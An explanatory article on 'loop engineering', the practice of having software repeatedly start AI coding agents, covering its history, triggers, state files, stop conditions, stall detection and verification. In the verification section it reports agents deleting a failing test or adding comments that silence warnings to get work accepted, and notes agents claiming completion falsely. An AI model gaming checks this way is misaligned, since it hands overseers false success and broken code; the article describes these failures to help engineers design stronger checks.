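# Loop engineering: running AI agents around the clock, what it costs and how it is overseen

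## What a loop is and where the practice came from

Loop engineering is the practice of building automated systems that prompt AI agents, so that a person doesn't have to write each instruction. The name dates from June 2026 and comes from software development. For about two years before that, a developer who used a coding agent typed a request, read the response and typed the next request. In a loop, software starts the agent on a schedule or in response to an event such as a failed test, checks the result, and then stops, starts the agent again or alerts a person.

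The idea spread fast, partly because well-known engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI promoted it. Developers have disagreed about how much of it is new, and some of that disagreement comes from the word "loop", which has at least three meanings in this field.

### Agents and the software around them

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Vendors charge for both input and output tokens. A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once. The request, the files the model has opened and the output of every command all have to fit inside it. When a session ends, its contents are lost, and a new session starts with only what a person or program saved to disk.

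An agent is a model that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as running commands or editing files, and acting on the results. A model cannot open a file or run a test on its own. The software that gives it tools, feeds it context and sets its limits is called the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) uses the equation "agent = model + harness" and examines the source code of eleven harnesses to see what they contain. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python, with a repeating block of code, one tool for shell commands, a list of messages and limits on cost and steps. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the products that come up most often in discussions of loops.

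Coding agents work in a repository, the shared store of a project's code and history. A change usually enters the shared code as a pull request, a proposal that other developers can review before someone merges it. Many projects run automated tests on every pull request, a practice called continuous integration (CI).

### Three meanings of "loop"

The first meaning of "loop" comes from basic programming and doesn't involve AI. A loop in this sense is an instruction, such as `while`, that makes a computer repeat a block of code until some condition changes.

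The second meaning is the agent cycle, the repetition inside a single run of an agent. The model reads a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the failure, edits again, and continues until it produces a final answer. Some sources call this the agent loop. The cycle comes with the harness, and *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) points out that it exists whether or not anyone designs it.

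Loop engineering takes its name from the third meaning, the outer system that starts run after run. In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) describes a pattern he kept seeing people build on top of coding agents. A machine picks up a task from a queue, attempts it and stops. The harness then determines whether the task is finished, even if the model has reported that it is. If it is not, the harness can continue the same session with another message, start a fresh session or pass the task to another machine.

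Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), an introduction from the Claude Code team, uses the example of adding a like button to a website. The developer asks for the button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns a result, and the developer tries the button and writes the next prompt. Suppose the button then goes out as a pull request, and an hour later a CI test fails and a colleague comments that the icon is wrong. With prompting, each round starts only when the developer writes a prompt, so they have to notice both problems, describe them to the agent, wait, look at the edit, and come back later to see whether the test passes.

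For the same situation Anthropic gives a one-line loop:

`/loop 5m check my PR, address review comments, and fix failing CI`

Claude Code then submits that sentence as a prompt every five minutes. On each run, the agent checks the pull request, deals with anything new and stops. The agent cycle and most of the work are the same in both versions, but with the loop the developer no longer has to notice when there is more to do.

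Published definitions do not separate the second and third meanings. IBM's explainer *What is loop engineering?* (Belcic and Stryker, 2026) describes agents that act, observe, decide and iterate until a task is complete, which could refer to the agent cycle or to a loop outside it. Anthropic's definition, agents "repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met", is so broad that a single typed prompt counts as a "turn-based loop". In *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng praises the "agentic coding loop", but his example is one long run in which an agent built and checked a typing app for about an hour before getting back to him. Developers who disagree about whether loops work wonderfully or produce a mess may therefore be talking about different things.

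### From ReAct to Ralph Wiggum

Engineers were designing feedback loops long before language models. Macedo traces the practice back to the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics and to autonomic computing, which described systems that manage themselves by repeatedly monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. Accounts of loops in language models usually start with ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2022. ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, so the model can use a tool's results in its next step of reasoning. Barbaste and colleagues credit ReAct with establishing the cycle on which most current agents are built.

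AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in the spring of 2023, brought the idea to a wide public. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 write its own list of subtasks and work through them. It was notorious for repeating steps without making progress. Better evidence for letting a model iterate came in March 2024, when Ng reported that GPT-3.5 in an agent loop scored up to 95.1% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, while the stronger GPT-4 scored 67.0% without one. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) cites that result as an example of the first of two levels at which developers ran agents in loops before the term "loop engineering" existed. The second level, which adds repetition across runs, appeared in July 2025 as a single line of shell script.

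The line comes from Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, who named the technique after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

This line contains all three meanings of "loop". The `while` is ordinary control flow with a condition that is always true, so it never ends by itself. `claude-code` starts an agent, which runs its own loop of tool calls until it finishes. The line as a whole is an outer loop that feeds the same file of instructions to a new agent each time the previous one stops.

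Huntley concedes that restarting the agent is wasteful, since every run has to read the project's specifications again. But he had a context window of about 170,000 tokens, and he found that results got worse as it filled up, so each run does only one thing. The agent reads the specifications and a plan file, picks the most important unfinished item, implements it, runs the relevant tests, updates the plan and saves its changes. The next agent starts with an empty context window and reads the updated plan from disk, where the system keeps what little memory it has.

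Huntley used Ralph to build a new programming language called CURSED, and he claims the technique could replace most outsourcing on new projects. He also reports that some mornings he woke up to code that did not compile, that he repeatedly threw out the to-do list, and that the repository was full of garbage and temporary files. He watched the agent's output for bad patterns and adjusted the prompt whenever he saw one.

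Others tried it within weeks. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* describes an August 2025 hackathon project in which, according to its write-up, a coding agent in a `while` loop "shipped 6 repos overnight". Anthropic later packaged the technique as a plugin, *Ralph Loop*. Unlike Huntley's line, the plugin ends the loop when Claude outputs an agreed phrase or reaches a maximum number of iterations.

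Coding agents then gained built-in commands for looping. According to the chronology in Lulla and colleagues, Claude Code gained `/loop` in March 2026, Codex gained goals in April, and Claude Code and the open-source agent Hermes added `/goal` in May. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes `/loop` as a way to re-run a prompt at an interval, for instance to watch a deployment. `/goal` keeps one session working until a condition holds. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) called the new command OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop", with an added token budget that can end it. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends a goal when the desired result is clear but the way to reach it is not, such as bringing a service's response time below a set figure, and an ordinary prompt for a one-off edit.

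### How the practice got its name

By the end of May 2026, the two best-known coding agents supported the practice. It had no agreed name yet, but it got one in less than a week.

In an interview published on 2 June, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said that he no longer prompted Claude because he had loops doing that. "My job is to write loops," he said. *AI编程正经历从提示词工程到循环工程的新范式转变* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, includes a longer version of the remark. A year earlier, Cherny had written code in an editor with autocomplete. By November he had uninstalled the editor and was prompting five to ten Claudes at a time.

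On 7 June Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and by then worked at OpenAI, told developers on X that they "should be designing loops that prompt your agents". Lulla and colleagues report that the post had passed eight million views by mid-July. Also on 7 June, Osmani (2026) quoted Steinberger in *Loop Engineering* and gave the practice that name, defining it as "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent". His example is a loop that starts every morning, reads the previous day's test failures and open issues, sends one agent to draft each fix and another to review it, opens pull requests, and leaves him whatever it could not handle. A year earlier, he wrote, this took a pile of shell scripts that only their owner could maintain. He also called himself sceptical and warned about token costs in the opening paragraph.

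The next day, Cherny spoke on stage at a Fortune conference. *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says …* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he had managed a few hundred agents that morning and, by his account, managed tens of thousands on some days. "It's actually another Claude that does the prompting," Cherny said. Few developers work near that scale. Cherny was also speaking about his own product, and both his employer and Steinberger's earn money when agents use more tokens. In Huxiu's *Claude Code之父谈Loop工程* (2026), published on 11 June, the writer Chi Jianqiang complained that Chinese tech media had presented what was essentially promotion for a Claude Code feature as a revolution. He pointed out that the prompt was still there, inside the loop.

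### A working definition, and four layers

In the summer of 2026, Lulla and colleagues set out to define loop engineering. There was almost no academic work on it, so they relied mainly on eleven practitioner sources, including blog posts, newsletters, a playbook and a podcast interview. They define it as designing "automated control structures" that repeatedly start coding agents. A schedule or an event triggers the agents, and each run has a stop condition that a machine can check. A *well-engineered* loop also carries progress from one run to the next, has something other than the implementing agent verify the results, caps the cost, restricts what an agent may change without approval, and specifies when a person should step in.

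The sources agree on most of this, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them build explicitly on Osmani's posts, as Lulla and colleagues themselves note, so they are partly repeating his list. The definition also leaves unclear whether a person can start a loop. Macedo lets a person be the trigger, but when Lulla and colleagues searched open-source projects for loops, they excluded any workflow that needed a person to start every run. A `/goal` command that a developer types by hand is a borderline case.

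Both papers place loops at the top of a stack of four practices, each containing the one before it. The table shows the units Lulla and colleagues assign to the layers and the question Macedo attaches to each.

| Layer | What it deals with | The question | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | One instruction | How do I ask? | Prompts and prompt templates |
| Context engineering | One model call | What does the agent know and remember? | Files of project notes such as AGENTS.md |
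| Harness engineering | One run of the agent cycle | What environment, tools and limits does the agent have? | Tool connections, sub-agents, written skills |
| Loop engineering | Repeated runs | What system finds, runs and verifies the work? | Schedules, stop conditions, state files, budgets |

Loop engineering arguably deserves its own name. An earlier study by Matthias Galster and colleagues mapped eight ways in which developers configure coding agents, and none of them determines when or how often an agent runs. But the distinction between harness and loop engineering is already blurring, because `/loop` and `/goal` now ship inside the harness. Nothing in the table makes prompt engineering obsolete, either. Macedo describes a loop as essentially a repeated prompt with scaffolding around it, so running a bad prompt on a timer repeats its flaws many times a day.

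### Is any of it new?

Some experienced engineers dismissed loop engineering as "a renamed cron job", and they were partly right. Cron is a Unix program that has started jobs at set times since the 1970s.

In July 2026 Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked developers what they meant by loops and drew on roughly 210 replies. According to Lulla and colleagues, he concluded that most of the concrete examples were of two familiar kinds, cron jobs and event-based triggers, with a more capable system now doing the work. People who answer a post are not a representative sample, but they could have described something stranger and mostly did not. Orosz thought the term was already "as good as obsolete" outside AI infrastructure because the commands were built into the tools. Lulla and colleagues answer that designing a loop out of built-in commands is still designing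 a loop. Max Kanat-Alexander, whom Orosz quoted, expected the tools to take care of whatever developers still had to know. Orosz also discussed a less charitable theory, that AI companies like loops because they use a lot of tokens.

Other critics agree that the problem is real and object only to the name. Pacheco writes in *Loop Engineering* that the term is new but that getting a machine to do useful engineering work without someone supervising every step is an old problem. Ronacher, who expects loops to become the normal way of working, says people have run versions of the outer loop since the early days of Claude Code.

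The best reply came from a commenter in Orosz's discussion thread who agreed with much of the criticism. The commenter wrote that loops repackage event-driven architecture but with "a fuzzy worker", and that this worker needs new engineering. A cron job that backs up a database does the same thing every night and normally returns an error code if it fails. An agent given the same prompt twice may make two different edits. It may also report that it has finished when it has not, and in an unattended loop that report goes to another piece of software.

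Repetition adds another difficulty. Ronacher finds that current models tend to respond to a local failure with a local defence, such as a fallback or an extra check, where a good engineer would make the failure impossible. One such patch is harmless, but when every run adds another, the code looks sturdier and becomes harder to understand. Ronacher presents this as his own judgment about code he cares about, but a nightly backup has no comparable way of going wrong. The sceptics are mostly right about how loops start, but cron users seldom had to decide, hundreds of times and unattended, whether to accept an agent's unpredictable work.

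Macedo considers a loop justified only when the result of one run changes the next action; otherwise it is a scheduled prompt. Ralph passes this test because each run leaves a changed plan for the next. The like-button loop also passes, since a fix that works leaves the following run with nothing to repair. A summary of Slack messages every morning, which Anthropic lists as an example of a time-based loop, fails because Tuesday's summary has no effect on Wednesday's. The test is stricter than the definition from Lulla and colleagues. Most of the loops they confirmed in open-source projects review pull requests automatically, and Macedo would not count those in which one review has no effect on the next.

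The terms began to change before any of this was settled. On 17 July 2026 Steinberger asked on X whether people were still talking about loops or had shifted to graphs. Within hours the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain had published a piece titled "Loop Engineering Is Dead. Enter Graph Engineering". A week later, the newsletter writer André Lindenberg described a graph as connecting several loops in which specialised agents do different tasks and share state. But "loop engineering" stayed in use. In August, Osmani (2026) was still refining his definition in *Practical Loop Engineering*, which was by then "an autonomous, self-correcting feedback cycle", and the technical publisher O'Reilly ran his essay of the same title on 2 November.

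## How a loop starts, remembers and stops

Suppose a small team with an online shop builds its own version of the morning loop Osmani described in June. Every weekday at 07:00, the loop reads the failed tests and the open issues (bug reports and requests in the team's tracker). It gives each one worth fixing to an agent, records the results and passes whatever it can't solve to Dana, the engineer on duty.

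```
every weekday at 07:00:
    notes = read the state file
    findings = failed tests + open issues
    if the loop could not read them: end as ERROR and alert Dana
    tasks = findings worth fixing, except those waiting for a person
    if there are no tasks: end as NOTHING TO DO

    for each task, most urgent first:
        repeat
            if the budget is spent: end as BUDGET SPENT and alert Dana
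            start a new agent with the task and the notes on it
            check the agent's change
            write the attempt and its result to the state file
        until the change passes, the agent is BLOCKED,
              or two attempts in a row make NO PROGRESS
        if the change passes: open a pull request
        otherwise: pass the task to Dana with the notes

    if every change passed: end as GOAL MET
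    otherwise: end with a list of what Dana has to look at
```

The whole agent cycle happens inside the line that starts an agent. A developer can write the other lines as ordinary code or as English instructions to another agent. English is quicker, but an agent may lose count where code would not, so limits on attempts and spending are safer in code.

Deciding what is "worth fixing" takes a lot of judgment. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani (2026) recommends tasks that fit into one session and have a clear pass or fail, such as adding a navigation bar with three named links, rather than "Build the entire dashboard". A failed test already provides a criterion, but someone has to turn an issue such as "search feels slow" into a measurable target first. Written rules also help with these decisions. Osmani maintains a popular open-source project whose guidelines say it doesn't accept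 translations, so a scheduled task can close pull requests that add them without asking him.

### What starts the loop

A loop can start when a person types a command, at a set time, or in response to an event such as a new pull request. A schedule such as "every weekday at 07:00" means different things on different schedulers, and Anthropic offers three for Claude Code.

The `/loop` command works only while a session is open on the developer's machine. If several runs come due while Claude is busy, it runs one when it is free and skips the rest. A scheduled task in the desktop app doesn't need an open session, but the computer has to be awake. When the computer wakes, the app makes one catch-up run, for the latest run it missed. A task set for 9am might therefore run at 11pm, so Anthropic suggests adding a guard to the prompt, such as an instruction to skip the review after 5pm. Cloud tasks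 run with the laptop closed, but at most once an hour. Anthropic's cloud scheduler skips runs if the connection to GitHub, the site that hosts the code, has expired, and it turns the task off after 72 hours. Dana's inbox would look the same whether there were no failures or the loop never ran, so the loop should write a line to a log every day.

An event trigger starts the loop when something happens, so the loop doesn't use tokens on repeated checks. In one of Anthropic's examples, a monitoring tool sends an alert to the task's web address when errors pass a threshold. Claude then traces the error through recent commits (saved changes to the code) and opens a draft pull request with a fix. Anthropic drops GitHub events above an hourly cap, so some can be missed. A cloud task can have several triggers, so a team that uses events for fast reactions can add a nightly check to catch what they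 missed.

Macedo classified the fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and found that a person starts 39 of them (78%), a schedule starts six and an event starts five. Lulla and colleagues would not count the 39 that a person starts as loops. The figures may not represent the loops that people run, because a catalogue may favour loops that strangers can copy and try at once. Macedo also coded the entries by hand, had to infer some answers from ambiguous text, and warns that another coder might classify some loops differently.

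### What the person hands over

Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts loops into four types, according to what the person no longer does. Even a loop that someone starts by hand can take over other parts of that person's work.

| Type | The person hands over | It starts with | It ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | The check | A typed prompt | Claude judges that it is done or needs more information |
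| Goal-based | The stop condition | A typed goal | The goal is met or the turns run out |
| Time-based | The trigger | A set interval | The work is complete or a person cancels it |
| Proactive | The prompt | A schedule or event, with nobody present | Each task meets its goal; the schedule continues until someone turns it off |

In a turn-based loop, the developer writes every prompt but leaves some of the checking to Claude. They write down the steps they would otherwise do by hand, such as opening the page, clicking the new button and looking for errors in the browser, and Claude follows them before reporting back. In a goal-based loop, the developer also no longer decides after each attempt whether to continue. In Anthropic's example, the goal is a score of 90 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages, with a limit of five tries. With a time-based loop, the developer doesn't have to remember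 to check.

In a proactive loop, a person still writes a standing instruction but no longer writes a separate request for each task, so "the prompt" is a slightly misleading name for what they give up. In Anthropic's example, the instruction is to check a feedback channel every hour and keep going until every bug report found has been dealt with. The shop's loop is of this type, since Dana's team never types "fix the refund email". The team could still build it in stages, running the triage by hand for a week or two and adding the schedule once the checks and limits prove reliable.

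### Why the notes are outside the model

At 07:00 on Tuesday, the agents have no memory of Monday. Monday's context windows are gone, and running a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers set during training. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) borrows Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

Ralph-style loops restart on purpose because the model's work gets worse as its context window fills. The usual alternative is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary and continues the same session. Anthropic tried both methods with agents that built whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. Compaction alone didn't fix this, but starting a fresh agent with a handover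 file did. Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so Anthropic's engineer dropped the restarts and ran one continuous session with compaction.

Restarting is thus partly a workaround for problems with particular models. In a daily loop there is little choice about whether to restart, because each cloud run opens a new session and needs a handover whichever model it uses.

Ryan Carson's version of Ralph, as Osmani describes it, spreads the handover over four places. The code's version history holds every change. A progress log records what each run tried, with any errors. A task list marks each item as passed or not, and AGENTS.md collects lessons about the project, such as a file that developers must always update together with another. The shop's loop keeps its log and task list in one state file. After Monday it looks like this:

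```
MONDAY, ended as BUDGET SPENT
checkout total test     pull request open, tests pass
slow search, issue 88   BLOCKED: needs production logs, asked Dana
refund email test       attempt 1 failed: replaced the fake mail server,
                        error unchanged: "expected 1 email, got 0"
```

The last entry is the most useful one. Without it, Tuesday's agent could easily replace the fake mail server again.

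Where the file is stored affects whether the next run can read it. A cloud run normally starts from the main version of the code and saves its work to a separate branch. If Monday's run saves its notes on that branch, Tuesday's run won't have them until someone merges it. It is safer to keep the notes in the issue tracker or on a branch that every run is instructed to read and update.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a small experiment with such notes. The test project had two login modules that looked equally suitable. The team had decided which one to use, but the decision appeared nowhere in the code. Without a record of it, agents in a new session repeated the mistake of choosing the wrong module every time. With the record they never did, and a small model benefited as much as a leading one. The result is so clear because the agents had no other way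 to find the answer. In a real project, an agent can often work out from the code what the notes leave out.

Even so, only 16 of the 50 loops that Macedo classified (32%) develop any lasting memory. The share that use state files may be lower still, because Macedo's category also includes other habits that keep a loop going, such as asking a person before doing anything irreversible.

### When the notes are wrong

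A state file carries mistakes forward as reliably as progress. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured a fairly mild case of this in instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which an agent reads at the start of every session. One such file, in the open-source project pyflow, gave a command for running certain tests. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026, but the old command stayed in the file through two later edits.

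The researchers planted small bugs in the code and had agents fix them with the outdated line in place, with a corrected line, or with no line. They did the same with outdated lines from two other projects, for a total of 732 runs on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Agents used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. The command usually ran no tests because the folder no longer existed. The agents had piped its output through another program to shorten it, so the computer reported that program's success instead of the test command's failure. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

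The damage was small. Agents nearly always found the right tests soon afterwards, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run, though that estimate comes from an exploratory analysis. None of the 732 runs repaired the file, which is more worrying for anyone running a loop because every later run would meet the same obstacle. Correcting the bad line saved Sonnet work, but deleting it didn't, because Sonnet then had to figure out how to run the tests.

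The agents had instructions to fix a bug but not to maintain documentation, and a loop can include both. Huntley, for example, tells Ralph to update the project's instruction file whenever it learns the right way to run something.

Unlike a wrong path, a wrong status may never produce an error. Suppose Dana gives the loop access to the production logs on Tuesday, but nobody updates the entry for issue 88, which is still marked as waiting for a person. The loop skips tasks with that status, so it will skip this one every morning without producing an error.

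Researchers who build memory systems for agents report similar problems. *LEDGER* (2026) lists memory systems that return an old value alongside the current one, give a guess more weight than what the user said, or bring back something the user deleted. *Stratum* (2026) identifies the problem that "a wrong note poisons future sessions" but leaves it for future work. Osmani describes a subtler problem, in which an agent learns a shortcut from a few unusual cases and then applies it everywhere.

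Huntley's planning prompt warns the agent that the plan file may be incorrect. When the file becomes unreliable, he deletes it and has a separate run write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications. This works because most of a plan can be rebuilt. The shop's loop can likewise take test results from the test system each morning, never from its notes. The notes then hold only what the loop can't look up elsewhere, such as which fixes failed and what it has asked Dana for. If every entry is dated, the loop can also repeat any request that has gone unanswered for a week.

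### Five ways to end

Macedo gives a loop five possible end states: success (goal met), no-op (nothing to do), blocked, stalled (no progress) and exhausted (budget spent). The shop's loop ran out of budget on Monday. On Wednesday it finds no new failures or issues, so it stops within a minute. The Codex app archives runs that find nothing and sends the others to an inbox, so people don't get a daily message that all is well.

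"Blocked" and "no progress" both put a task in Dana's inbox, but she has to respond to them differently. A blocked agent lacks something only a person can supply, such as access to the logs, and Dana can unblock it in a minute. An agent that makes no progress has everything it asked for and still can't solve the problem. Giving it another morning is probably a waste, so Dana has to find a different approach or take over.

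Of the fifty loops in Macedo's catalogue, 37 (74%) name their end states. That share is encouraging, but the catalogue only describes the loops and doesn't record them running. Writing "stop when stalled" into a loop is easier than getting it to detect a stall.

Built-in commands handle some of these endings. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model reads the conversation after each of Claude's turns and judges whether a goal set with `/goal` is not yet met, met or impossible. If the goal is not yet met, Claude keeps working, with the model's reason as guidance. If the model judges it impossible, Claude Code ends the goal and records it as failed. If Claude goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops and returns control to the user with the goal still set.

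The schedule continues after the morning's work ends. A recurring `/loop` deletes itself after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. If Claude chooses its own intervals, it can also end the loop when the task is complete. A cloud task runs until someone turns it off, so a team needs to know who owns each one.

### Detecting a lack of progress

The simplest detector looks for repeated tool calls. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts consecutive calls to the same tool with identical arguments, so reading the next page of a file resets the count. At five identical calls, the harness inserts a reminder for the agent. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) set the threshold at three and found such repetition in 12.4% of one model's samples, often shortly before the model gave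 up.

Counting calls alone can raise false alarms. An agent that edits the code and runs the same tests after every edit is working properly, however often it repeats the command. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) therefore counts an action together with the situation in which the agent takes it, and intervenes when

N(k, a) ≥ 2

Here k is a summary of the current situation, a is the action the agent proposes, and N is the number of times it has already taken that action in that situation. The detector intervenes before the agent can take the action a third time. The summary has to leave out anything that changes by itself, such as the step number, or no two summaries would ever match. That system used clearly defined facts such as a location and an inventory. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent might be the current code plus the latest test results.

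Exact matching also misses an agent that keeps rewording the same bad idea. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring how similar recent actions are, or tracking a number that should improve, such as the count of passing tests. Osmani uses the second method in a goal for speeding up a slow web page. Each turn must improve at least one measurement, and the agent must stop after two turns without improvement or ten turns in total.

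A rule like that can cut off an agent that is slowly narrowing down the cause of a hard bug. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) therefore adds a second check. When a rule flags a possible dead end, a model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck. The model is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress, such as failures that change from one attempt to the next.

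*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes how a detector caught an agent repeating itself in a real run. The detector uses fixed rules, without a model, to look for patterns such as a repeated failing command or repeated reading without an edit. At turn 32 of a task from the Django web framework, it found that the agent had reissued the same arguments after seven turns without changing any source code. The harness then prompted the agent to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

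With this detector and two other sets of rules switched on, the model Qwen3.6 solved 72 of 169 bug-fixing tasks, compared with 43 without them. Lewis tested the three sets only together, and one of them shortened old tool output to save space in the context window. That shortening may account for most of the improvement, because the context window in the test was very small and the advantage nearly disappeared with a large one.

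Each of these detectors covers only a single run. If a loop starts a new agent for each attempt, the detector resets to zero every time, so the loop needs to keep its own count in the state file. On Tuesday a new agent tries the refund test and gets the same error as on Monday, "expected 1 email, got 0". The count is now two attempts without progress, and the task goes to Dana with notes on both.

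Thursday is the day to stop early. Fourteen tests have failed overnight. The first agent can't connect to the test database, and the second, working on a different test, gets the same error. The pseudocode would carry on through all fourteen, because each one is a new task. An agent might even get a test to pass by removing its need for the database, which would leave the shop with a worse test and the same outage. The loop should end after the second task and send Dana one message about the database. It needs another line for this:

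```
if two tasks in a row hit the same outside error: end as BLOCKED and alert Dana
```

### Errors that look like success

On Friday the loop's login to the test system has expired, and its request for the failed tests returns an empty list. The pseudocode checks whether it could read the findings before it counts them, so the loop ends as ERROR and alerts Dana. Without that check, it would end as NOTHING TO DO and archive the run, as it did on Wednesday.

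Macedo insists that neither an error nor an exhausted budget may count as success. Otherwise the next run reads the record and moves on as if the work were done, and a person who reads only the summary doesn't notice the problem.

Current tools make this confusion easy. In the run history of a cloud task, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Anthropic warns that blocked network requests and work that Claude couldn't complete appear in the transcript, not in the status. The shop's loop therefore has to record its own end state, and Dana should read that record instead of the status.

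The `/goal` command handles some errors better. If the login fails, the credit runs out or the model is unavailable, Claude Code clears the goal with a warning that gives the cause. After a temporary problem such as an overloaded server, it leaves the goal active.

Anthropic recommends putting a turn limit in the condition itself, with words such as "or stop after 20 turns", but none of the three verdicts is for running out of turns, so the outcome at the limit is unclear. Read literally, "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is satisfied at turn 20 even if every test is still failing. A loop that uses `/goal` should therefore check the test results before it records a success.

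## How a loop decides that work is done

In the shop's loop, the line "check the agent's change" replaces a person's judgment. A developer who prompts an agent by hand reads each answer and loses only a few minutes to a bad one. Nobody reads the loop's answers at 07:00, so if a bad fix passes the check, the loop records a success, opens a pull request and goes on to the next task.

Retrying makes a weak check worse. In *Loop Engineering: The Verifier Is the Whole Game*, Mitra (2026) points out that a loop that tries again until something passes selects for whatever passes. Mitra has watched a loop told to make the tests pass delete the failing test, and another told to reduce style warnings add comments that switch the warnings off. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A better prompt makes a good attempt more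 likely, but the check determines which attempts the team keeps.

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance lets wrong work through, and a false rejection turns right work away.

### Five levels of checking

Macedo ranks checks in five levels, from most to least rigorous. For each level, the table gives an example from the shop and the number of loops, out of the fifty in Macedo's catalogue, that rely mainly on that level.

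| Level | Example in the shop | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact test | The refund test expects one email and gets one | 25 |
| 2. Rule | The change touches no file outside the email module | 10 |
| 3. Delayed real-world result | No customer reports a missing refund email in the week after release | 3 |
| 4. Model as judge | A second model scores the email's wording against the shop's style guide | 11 |
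| 5. Human approval | Dana approves a trial refund through the real payment system | 1 |

70% of the loops rely on the first two levels, where software gives an immediate answer that needs no interpretation. Another 22% rely mainly on a model's opinion. The levels overlap a little, since Macedo puts a program's exit code on level 1 but lists "tests" under level 3, and most test suites report their result as an exit code.

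Macedo's main advice is not to pretend that level 4 is level 1. It is also possible to rely too much on a conclusive check, because the ladder ranks checks by how conclusive they are and ignores how much they cover. The refund test can prove that one email went out even if the email states the wrong amount. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes this trade-off for the checks used to train the team's coding models. Tests take few resources to run and are fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Model judges cover more but are easier to fool. Expert reviewers cover a lot and are hard to fool, but there are never enough of them.

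Many vague goals can be turned into exact checks with some effort. Mitra's example is "the refactor is clean", where a refactor is a rewrite that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. This goal becomes three checks: the tests still pass, the functions that other programs call have the same signatures, and no file outside the target module has changed. For a project that migrated tens of thousands of data notebooks, the strongest check was to run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. Because that took significant computing time for each notebook, Mitra recommends running such checks only on a sample weighted towards the riskiest cases.

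### How a second model sends the agent back to work

Claude Code's `/goal` command shows how a loop can use a model as its checker. Suppose Dana types this:

`/goal the refund email test passes and git status shows no changed test files`

According to Anthropic, the command then works as follows:

1. Claude Code starts a turn immediately, with the condition itself as the instruction.
2. Claude edits the code, runs the test and finishes its turn.
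3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model.
4. The second model returns a verdict and a short reason, such as "not yet met: the test still reports 0 emails".
5. Claude Code starts another turn and gives Claude that reason as guidance.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the verdict changes or something else ends the goal. The second model can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. If Claude never runs `git status`, the second model has no evidence for half of Dana's condition. Anthropic therefore advises people to state how Claude should prove the result. The second model is a level 4 check, but it can read the output of a level 1 test. A team that wants the exact test to determine when work is done can instead use a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever Claude tries to finish.

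In an ordinary session, Claude decides for itself when it is done. But an agent that has convinced itself that a wrong fix is right will use the same reasoning to approve it. Anthropic's Claude Code team recommends a reviewer with a fresh context because the first agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. By that standard, the `/goal` checker is only partly separate. It is usually a different model, but it reads the whole conversation, including Claude's explanations of why its work is correct.

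Mitra ranks checkers by how little they share with the agent that did the work. A script ranks highest because it shares nothing, followed by a model from another family that starts with a fresh context, and then the same model in a new session. The same model continuing the same conversation doesn't count as a checker. Only nine of Macedo's fifty loops divide the work between a maker and a separate checker, though a loop with a good exact test may not need a second agent.

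Experiments support the ranking. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models check answers to questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often accepted answers were right than unchecked ones. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different family. The more two models' answers resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. The strongest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, possibly because they already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 models stopped to reconsider in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These were all open models of modest size answering set questions, so the direction of the results probably carries over to coding agents better than the size of the gains does.

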